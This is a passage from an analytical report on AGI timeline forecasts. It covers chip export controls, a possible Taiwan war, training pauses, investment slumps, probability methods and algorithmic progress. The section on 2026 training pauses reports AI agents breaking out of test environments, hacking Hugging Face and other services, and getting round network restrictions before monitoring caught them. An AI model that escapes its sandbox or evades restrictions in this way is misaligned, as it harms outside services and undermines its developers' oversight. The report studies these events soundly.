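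The effect on China as a whole should be milder. Hindustan Times cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute. If China's compute normally triples each year, losing a quarter of it would set the country back about three months. At the same growth rate, a developer that rented four-fifths of its compute abroad and lost access to that share would fall almost a year and a half behind. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, whereas smaller companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai have no profits to fund them during a delay.

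In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the founder of a company that only builds products on existing models says such companies have noticed little effect from the restrictions, because they rarely train their own models.

#### Why the frontier hardly slows

Before the rule, Chinese developers were about six months behind the leading American ones, and the rule does not restrict the compute that American companies use. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap to widen in the near term. Forecasters who expect an American company to build the first AGI therefore have little reason to change their date, but those predicting when China or several countries will have AGI should probably choose a later one.

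The rule also gives Chinese companies a strong reason to buy Chinese chips, which may partly offset its effects over time. Local manufacturers supplied 40% of the country's AI processors in 2025, and the bank UBS estimates their share could reach almost 90% by 2028, according to Hindustan Times. For now their factories are struggling. The memory maker CXMT has begun to produce HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies have shipped since 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. The consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, the next American export control will do less damage.

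### A blockade or invasion of Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would directly disrupt frontier AI development, because the leading American developers depend on the same chip manufacturer, TSMC. It makes all of Nvidia's data-centre processors, according to Tom's Hardware. A 2021 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips, those below 10 nanometres. That share is probably lower now, because TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona. But processors also need packaging, and most of TSMC's packaging lines are in Taiwan. Without those lines, even memory made in South Korea would be of little use for AI accelerators.

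AI companies could not get through the shortage by outbidding other buyers, as chipmakers did with helium, because they already use nearly all of the advanced packaging themselves. Samsung and Intel also make advanced processors, but designers would first have to adapt their chips to a different manufacturing process. Chips in warehouses and in transit might keep installations going for a few months, though any estimate of their number is a guess.

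A complete blockade would stop shipments and eventually production, even if the factories were undamaged, because Taiwan imports nearly all its energy. An invasion might destroy the factories or cut them off from the foreign parts, software and engineers they need. The 2021 report estimated that replacing Taiwan's chip foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. It could well take longer, because every country would be ordering the same lithography machines at once.

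The following table assumes that installed compute would otherwise triple each year and that Taiwan makes 90% of new AI chips. The 90% figure is illustrative, not measured.

| What happens | Delay in installed compute |
|---|---|
| A six-month blockade | 5 months |
| A one-year blockade | 10 months |
| Taiwan's factories are lost for four years, while output elsewhere triples each year | 2 years |
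| Taiwan's factories are lost for four years, while output elsewhere stays at its first-year level | 3½ years |

The last two rows differ by a year and a half because of what happens in the rest of the world. Output elsewhere would probably not triple each year, since new factories take so long to build, but governments would have strong reasons to spend heavily on them. Governments might also take over existing data centres for military work, which would delay commercial developers further, or fund AI as a weapon, which could speed up research. Nobody has good evidence on any of this.

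The probability of such a war is also a matter of judgement, because China has never tried to invade Taiwan's main island and forecasters have no past attempts to count. In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi Jinping had told China's armed forces to be ready for an invasion by 2027, but that this did not mean he had decided to launch one. Small differences in the estimated annual chance become large over ten years, with 1% a year adding up to about 10% and 5% a year to about 40%.

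The timing of an invasion matters as much as its probability, because an invasion in 2030 could not delay AGI that arrived in 2029. If the invasion came shortly before AGI would otherwise have arrived, developers might already have most of the chips they needed, especially if AI could by then improve its own software without more compute. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2040 rather than 2029 has to allow for many more years in which a war could start, and the chips needed might not exist yet when it started.

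## Pauses, regulation and funding, and the combined odds of interruption

Developers, governments and investors can also choose to slow AI development. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their work for days or weeks. A treaty or a collapse in investment could delay AGI by years, so forecasters need a way to combine short, likely interruptions with long, unlikely ones.

### The training pauses of 2026

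In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had since paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning on models meant for release. Smaller runs continued, but the largest planned run was still on hold, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reports.

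On 20 September another agent got round the network restrictions on its training environment and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The company abandoned that training run and paused the training of its newest models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI did not announce the pause until 25 September or the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anyone following the news in mid-October would have thought training was still paused.

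OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model, in late September. The model had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November (Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026)). Shelving a release doesn't necessarily slow research much, because the company can still use the model internally.

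Anthropic's main pause came later and did not follow an incident. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with security in January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The delay was still in effect in early December.

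Outsiders cannot verify much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The post nevertheless accepts that Anthropic delayed something. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk.

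### How far a pause moves the date

Amodei describes six weeks as "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The forecaster Eli Lifland estimates that the delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Both may be right, because a six-week delay can erase much of Anthropic's lead over a rival while the company's other research, and everyone else's, continues.

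Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more than the six-week delay because the wait recurs with each such model. If Anthropic kept to the rule while AI took over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

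Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates for such a rule are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, assuming it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. All his figures are medians of wide distributions.

A pause at one company delays the first AGI only if that company would have built it, and only until a rival catches up:

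delay of the first AGI = the shorter of the pause and the lead

If the leading developer is three months ahead and pauses for six, the runner-up reaches AGI three months after the leader would have. Kokotajlo once asked an audience of about a hundred people, some 40% of them from frontier AI companies, how far ahead the first company to automate its research would be. The typical answer was three months, and the audience expected the company to give up a third of that lead for safety (Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026)). By that guess, voluntary restraint would delay AGI by one month.

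A law that bound all American developers would raise the limit to their lead over China. Amodei says this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Holding AI back for longer would require China's agreement. The AI Futures Project advocates such an agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which includes a pause of a couple of years, according to Semafor's *View*.

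No such agreement was in force in early December. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers stay below a shared limit on capability until they can monitor their models better. He suggests measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. However, developers test this on different data, and training after pretraining can make a model more capable without changing its score, as Exame notes. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive argues for slowing down but calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

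### Why progress brings its own brakes

Training pauses, unlike earthquakes, are more likely in a year of rapid AI progress than in a slow one. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, OpenAI explained its two-week pause by saying that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. A weak agent that escapes from its test environment can do little harm, but one that can break into other companies' computers gives its developer a strong reason to stop and governments a reason to step in.

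Forecasters who use a fixed yearly chance of a pause miss this connection. If each doubling of the time horizon carries a 10% chance of a serious pause, the 7.4 doublings from a 12-hour horizon to one working year carry a 54% chance of at least one, whether they take two years or four. With a 10% chance per year instead, the total would be 19% over two years and 34% over four, so faster progress would seem less likely to be interrupted simply because it takes less time.

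More capable models can also make pauses less necessary. OpenAI expects AI to do most of its security work soon, which would let its defences improve along with its models. The company rated the September incident as less serious than the earlier ones, but it expects to need more pauses as the technology develops (Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*). Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that some unreleased models were harder to control, and that one option under discussion was to stop training even stronger ones. Neither company has announced such a decision, according to Exame.

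### A fall in investment

AI developers could also slow down because they run out of money. Wiblin puts the industry's capital spending in 2026 at perhaps $600 billion, far more than its data centres earn. Until revenue catches up, growth depends on investors who expect large profits later.

Even a record share sale would fund AI spending only briefly. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest stock-market debut in history, according to UA.News. That would cover about seven weeks of the industry's capital spending. Anthropic's own compute spending is near $40 billion a year and growing fourfold annually, so the money would pay for a little less than a year of its compute if the company had no other income.

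If investors lost confidence, developers would cancel orders for chips and data centres, but the chips they already had would keep working. The growth factors from Genewein and colleagues give an estimate of the delay. If spending on hardware stops growing, cheaper computation (1.5-fold a year) and better algorithms (threefold) still raise effective compute 4.5-fold a year, instead of 11.25-fold. Suppose the slump lasts two years and growth then returns to its old pace:

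| Spending on hardware | Delay if algorithms improve as before | Delay if algorithms slow in line with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Stays level for two years | 9 months | 17 months |
| Halves at once and stays there for two years | 1 year | nearly 2 years |

These figures are rough. They are calculated as if the compute in use were proportional to a year's spending, which overstates the loss because chips last several years. They also leave out any delay before suppliers return to their old pace, although memory makers could not do so at once after their 2023 cutbacks.

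A slump and a pause could also make each other worse. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) interprets the 14-day wait, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, as a sign of pressure from investors who want new models quickly. The six-week delay did not visibly frighten investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds also had to buy the stock that day. A year-long pause would test investors much more, because a developer would have no better models to sell while still paying for its data centres.

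### Ten probabilities multiplied together

One way to include interruptions in a forecast is to list everything that must go right and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for a forecasting contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which they take to mean under $25 an hour. It must also be in use on a large scale by 2043. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded:

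| What must happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% |
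| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect regulation because computers that think and talk, and get cheaper every year, would make people fear for their jobs and governments fear for national security. An expensive superintelligent AI might also advise people to slow down, which is one reason for the 90% figure. The figure for war covers both an invasion of Taiwan and an attack by a country such as Russia if a rival's AGI threatens its economy and military power. They expect the risk of natural pandemics to fall and the risk of engineered ones to rise. They assume about a 10% chance of a depression in twenty years and a 50% chance that it would reduce investment enough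 to push AGI past 2043, which gives a 5% chance of delay.

The five probabilities of avoiding derailment multiply to about 38%:

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.377

Interruptions are therefore not the main reason for the low total. Even with no chance of war, regulation or any other interruption, the total would be only 1.1%, the product of the probabilities of the first five steps.

Multiplying the probabilities in a long list of steps like this produces a low number. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have an 11% chance of all happening. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they answer two objections in advance.

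The first concerns links between the events. A war can cause a depression, and a world that has avoided war is also less likely to suffer one. If the five derailment figures were set without considering such links, the chance of avoiding all five could be from 15%, if the derailments never overlapped, to 70%, if the smaller risks arose only alongside the largest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they already accounted for earlier steps in their figures. For example, they raised their estimates for war and regulation because they were imagining a world on its way to AGI. But they base their figure for depression on a historical rate of one every 200 years and don't visibly adjust it for having avoided a war. Correcting this would change little, since even a 70% chance of avoiding all five would raise the final answer only to about 0.7%.

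The other objection is that success in one area can make up for failure in another. For example, very efficient algorithms would need fewer chips, so chip production might not have to expand. Critics compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five varying quantities is above average by requiring every one of them to be above average. If each independently has an even chance, all five will be above average only 1 time in 32, while the sum can be above average half the time.

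Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their steps are generic and don't assume any particular algorithm or design. Their running-cost step also combines a wide range of possible computing needs with a range of hardware improvements, so better software can make up for worse hardware in that step. This answers part of the objection, but it leaves open how much an expensive early AGI could speed up work on robots and chips, which is where they and their critics differ most. Sanders replied to readers that the estimates already include a large speed-up, though he did not expect even superhuman AI to replace semiconductor transistors within 15 years.

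The multiplication also counts any delay past the contest's 2043 deadline as a failure. A war that delays AGI from 2042 to 2046 counts the same as one that prevents it forever, while a delay from 2030 to 2034 doesn't count at all. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give much higher odds for later dates. Sanders has guessed about 3% by 2053, and their estimate for 2100 is 41%.

Most forecasters use "AGI" to mean AI that matches people at all cognitive work. The 0.4% estimate also requires robots, a price below $25 an hour and enough chips to transform the economy. Dropping those three steps and leaving the rest unchanged raises the combined probability to about 9%. On the paper's assumptions, the true figure would probably be higher, because AGI without those requirements could arrive earlier, leaving less time for something to derail it.

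### Adding delays to an undisturbed date

A forecaster can instead estimate when AGI would arrive if nothing interrupted progress, and then add the delays. Suppose that date is ten years away, and that each of those ten years carries a 3% chance of an event that stops progress for four years. The chance of at least one interruption is

1 − 0.97^10 = 26%

The average delay is 10 × 0.03 × 4 = 1.2 years, but the possible outcomes are far apart:

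| Interruptions | Chance | AGI arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 10 years |
| One | 22.8% | 14 years |
| Two | 3.2% | 18 years |
| Three or more | 0.3% | 22 years or more |

The interruptions move the mean arrival date by more than a year but leave the median at ten years. The date by which AGI is 90% likely to have arrived moves from ten years to 14. The interruptions cut the chance of AGI arriving within ten years to 74%, but they cut the chance of it arriving within 14 years only to 97%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's method gives one such number for one deadline, so it can't show how quickly the odds recover afterwards.

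Real forecasts are already spread over many years, so a risk of interruption does move their medians. The invented forecaster from the start of this report had a median of 2032. If that forecast left out interruptions, adding the same 3% risk moves the median about ten months, from spring 2032 to early 2033. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 falls from 40% to 37%, and the chance that it has not arrived by the end of 2060 rises from 10% to 13%.

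A rare, long interruption and a frequent, short one can have the same average effect. A 1% yearly chance of a twelve-year halt also adds 1.2 years to the mean, but the halt has a 90% chance of not happening within the ten years. OpenAI's two halts in 2026 are an example of short, frequent interruptions. They add up to 25 days, or 7% of the year. If all progress had stopped on those days, and every later year lost as many, ten years of progress would take about nine months longer. The real effect is smaller because much of the work continued.

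The calculation relies on several simplifications. It treats every interruption as a complete stop, although a chip shortage or a slump would only slow progress. It adds the delays together, although a war and the depression it caused would overlap. It also keeps the yearly chance constant, although pauses probably become more likely as AI improves. A forecaster can change any of these assumptions, which is easier than correcting a single product of ten numbers. The yearly chance of an interruption, whether an AI treaty or a war over Taiwan, is still the hardest input to find.

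### Forecasts that assume no interruption

Many forecasters stop at the undisturbed date. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave dates for the Automated Coder that are "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible":

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
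| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Even Lifland's late date of October 2070 assumes that nobody chooses to slow down, so it reflects only his uncertainty about the technology.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", a condition missing from the post's full title, in which the intelligence explosion looks like it "Will Happen in 2027 After All".

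To get the chance that the event will actually happen in 2027, a reader has to add the chance of a slowdown. Suppose the conditional forecast is 60%, a substantial slowdown has a 25% chance, and the event has only a 10% chance in 2027 if there is one. If the slowdown is equally likely whether AI is progressing fast or slowly, the result is

0.60 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 47.5%

The chance has dropped from above 50% to slightly below it. If the slowdown happens only when AI is on course to reach the milestone in 2027, the chance falls to 37.5%. This second case may be more realistic, since rapid progress is what alarms developers and governments. Some readers also doubt the conditional forecast. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and adds that deliberate pacing would delay it further.

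The AI Futures Project's forecasters are also campaigning for a slowdown, although their dates assume there won't be a substantial one. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they succeed and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, the missed date will not show that they misjudged the technology. But the forecast would be hard to score fairly unless they had said beforehand how long a pause must last to count as substantial.

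Readers can make the opposite mistake of treating a proposed slowdown as a forecast. When the project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, Twyman concluded in *The Good News* that its forecast had moved from 2027 to 2040. According to Qubit, the project presents such documents as strategy scenarios, not predictions. A month after publication, the project's three forecasters gave median dates for the Automated Coder ranging from November 2027 to January 2030.

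## Unforeseen discoveries, and discoveries that may still be needed

Even without a pause, war or slump, the arrival date of AGI depends on how quickly researchers find better methods. Forecasters who extend a trend in AI progress assume that discoveries will keep coming at about the same rate as before. An unforeseen discovery could make AGI arrive sooner. If AGI requires a discovery that nobody has made yet, it could arrive much later than they predict, however much compute developers have.

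### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Outsiders can't usually observe algorithmic progress directly. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, researchers estimate it as the improvement in AI that extra training compute doesn't account for, much as economists estimate technological progress as the growth that extra labour and capital don't account for. AI researchers express algorithmic progress as a fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. If a new model matches last year's best with a third of the compute, algorithms have improved threefold.

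The standard estimate of how quickly methods improve comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger models and more data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a nearly threefold reduction each year.

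Their model assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho admits in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this is clearly false, and that by one critic's argument the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed to reach the same capability.

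Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. Among models that share the same methods and differ only in size, the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

capability = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures how good the methods are. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). On average, k was 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models, so the compute needed falls by a factor of about six each year.

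Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it has a large effect. The Llama 2 models alone give a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while the Llama 3.1 models give a k of 0.12 and a twentyfold yearly gain. The researchers don't know why Llama 3.1 differs so much. Their estimates range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain per year.

The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each capability level, it fits a trend line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median line shows a 16-fold yearly fall in compute, and a weighted average of the lines shows a 60-fold fall. These lines are often based on only a few models. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and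 used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply that efficiency improves 5^12-fold a year, or about 240 million-fold.

MIRI's post measures how fast developers catch up with a capability someone has already reached. They can copy published methods or train a small model on a larger one's answers. Estimates usually count only the small model's compute, which makes the saving look enormous. If the compute needed to match a capability fell 60-fold in a year, a second company could match the first AGI soon after it appeared, but we could infer much less about when the first would appear.

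Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. He adds that trivial things might have influenced the guess.

### What the rate does to the date

Suppose AGI needs a million times more effective compute than today's best models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and reaches the target in 5.1 years. If they improve sixfold a year, it takes 4.1 years. The full range of rates for algorithmic progress in Ho and Denain's paper gives between 2.5 and 8.6 years.

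The spread shrinks if the forecaster estimates the requirement from past progress. Someone who thinks AGI needs five more years of progress at the recent rate expects it in five years, regardless of how much of that progress comes from compute and how much from algorithms. The split matters if compute growth changes. For example, if compute growth slowed from fivefold to twofold a year and algorithms kept improving as before, the same progress would take 7.6 years if algorithms improve threefold a year and six years if they improve fiftyfold.

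The rate of efficiency progress also affects whether AI could keep accelerating its own development on a fixed stock of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* simulates this many times, varying the uncertain inputs, and an intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of the runs. It never occurs in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85% of the fastest fifth. Knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

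### Many small gains or a few large ones

An average rate doesn't show how regularly the discoveries arrive. Josephson quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies often find ways to cut compute about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold. Six 1.2-fold savings multiply to a threefold gain. If a developer averages six of these a year, at random times, it has about a 1 in 400 chance of finding none in a given year. Tenfold discoveries arriving at random, once every 2.1 years on average, would produce the same average rate of progress, but 62% of years would bring no gain, and a given five-year period would have a 9% chance of bringing none.

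Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains to many incremental changes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find those changes and mostly couldn't. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

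Together with the switch to the transformer, the changes they tested produced a 7.9-fold gain, far less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains. Adding other studies' estimates for better data and other improvements brought the total to about 76-fold. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

The researchers then trained models of several sizes and found that most of the gap depends on scale. Before the transformer, most language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time. A transformer can compare all the words in a passage at once, and its advantage over an LSTM grows with training compute. By extrapolation, Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage at 352-fold for the compute of 2023. A better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, was worth another 3.7-fold, and all the other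 changes together 2.6-fold:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The two big changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which leaves a 6.5-fold gap to the 2024 estimate.

If this is right, measured algorithmic progress can continue for years without any new ideas. A fixed transformer design seems to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM trained on the same compute, because developers use more compute each year. The same design shows no improvement over a slightly older transformer. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63% could mistake growing compute for a steady supply of discoveries.

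However, Ho points out that the results are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude of compute. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. LSTMs might also do better if researchers tuned them as carefully as they have tuned transformers.

Better data may explain much of the rest. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han (2026) took a representative public model design and text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. At the largest scale they tested, better data had cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better designs had cut it 3.7-fold. Improving data takes a lot of filtering and testing, which is more predictable than inventing a new architecture, and automated researchers could probably do it. But most of the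 newer collections are selections from the same scrape of the web, so filtering can't keep yielding gains forever. The total improvement was only 1.57-fold a year, which Patel and Han attribute partly to the small size of their models.

### The transformer and reasoning models

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, mainly as a better design for machine translation. Within a year, OpenAI had built its first GPT model on it. Small tests showed only part of the transformer's advantage. According to Ho's summary of the Gundlach experiments, its advantage over an LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations, 26-fold at thirty times as much compute, and about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute, and it kept growing. Even a forecaster who knew about the design from the first day would have had to guess how far it would scale.

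The second surprise was the use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. The model works through a problem in many written steps, a program checks the final answer, and training reinforces the attempts that succeeded. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched o1 with less training compute. After October 2024, every model that set a new record on the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues was a reasoning model.

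Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o, an ordinary model, would have needed about ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1, a reasoning model, on three science and mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models also cost much more to run, because they write so much before answering.

Few forecasters expected these results. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2, so a researcher who had the idea early could not have shown that it worked.

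AI capabilities began to improve faster at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Someone who extended the earlier trend in April 2024 would have predicted that the score reached in April 2026 would arrive in January 2028, 21 months too late.

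The timing doesn't quite fit, since the index sped up five months before o1 came out. The estimated date may be imprecise, or something else may have contributed to the speed-up. When Ho, Denain and colleagues tested their method of detecting accelerations on artificial data with a steady trend, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar change in METR's time horizons, which began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures. On those three, a pair of straight lines predicts held-out data better than a single accelerating curve.

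A discovery that saves compute once changes a forecast less than one that changes how fast effective compute grows. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a single tenfold saving brings every later milestone forward by one year, and a 1.2-fold saving by 29 days. If the exponential growth rate doubles, the error in a forecast that missed the change grows every year. In late 2024, nobody could tell whether reasoning training would be a one-time saving or a change in the growth rate.

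### The dispute over a missing ingredient

Forecasts such as Hassabis's 2028 or 2029 leave little time to discover something fundamentally new, develop it and scale it up. But Genewein and colleagues, who are researchers at his company, think it equally possible that progress will continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade and that current methods will reach their limits by then.

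Several well-known researchers think AGI needs something that current methods lack. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argues that language models won't reach human-level intelligence because they learn too little about the physical world from text. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because current systems don't keep learning as they are used. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, calls the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026 on (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025)).

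Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, draws a similar conclusion from what the laboratories buy. They pay a supply chain of companies to build exercises that teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He argues that this effort would be pointless if an AI that learns as people do were close, because it could pick up such skills by itself. The laboratories might reply that the exercises improve their products now, and that those products can help find whatever is missing.

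Toby Ord gives the most detailed version of the argument in an interview that 80000_Hours (2026) summarises in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. Reinforcement learning transformed mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers, which lets a model try again and again, but most work can't be checked this way. An AI learning to run a café by trial and error would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. Ord also doubts that current systems can invent new concepts or decide which questions are worth asking.

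#### What the results of 2026 show

In mathematics and software, current methods have gone much further than many sceptics expected. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in one batch, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They also cite an AI system that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted repairs for them. Some of the mathematical results are still unconfirmed, and even the confirmed ones don't refute Ord, because a computer can check most of this work.

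An AI system came closer to what Ord considers missing when it disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. The disproof used a link between two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. Ord finds this impressive but notes that a person had posed the question. Claude Mythos Preview's success in Anthropic's test of research decisions is also evidence against his view, although researchers had already chosen the problems involved.

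The evidence on learning from experience is mixed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test in which AI systems play a complex board game repeatedly, and found that they struggle to improve with practice. *EdgeBench* (2026) measured how much AI agents improve over two hours on each of 18 tasks. Between September 2025 and April 2026, the gain grew about eightfold, and newer models turned a larger share of their attempts into improvements instead of just trying more often. But improving at one task for two hours is much easier than learning throughout a career, and an agent could do well on this test yet remember nothing the next day.

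The least tested part of the dispute concerns work whose answers can't be checked. One objection to fast progress is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that this and other data shortages would slow acceleration without stopping it. Its argument is about what more capable AI could do, and no experiment has confirmed it yet.

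The results of 2026 show that systems built on language models can produce something new, contrary to the strongest form of scepticism, but not that the same methods will be enough for every kind of cognitive work. Ord thinks it may take years to find out whether they will. He says that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, this may indicate that AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough. His median date for AI that could transform the world is 2038, with an 80% interval from about three years to more than a hundred years away.

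### The wait for an unknown discovery

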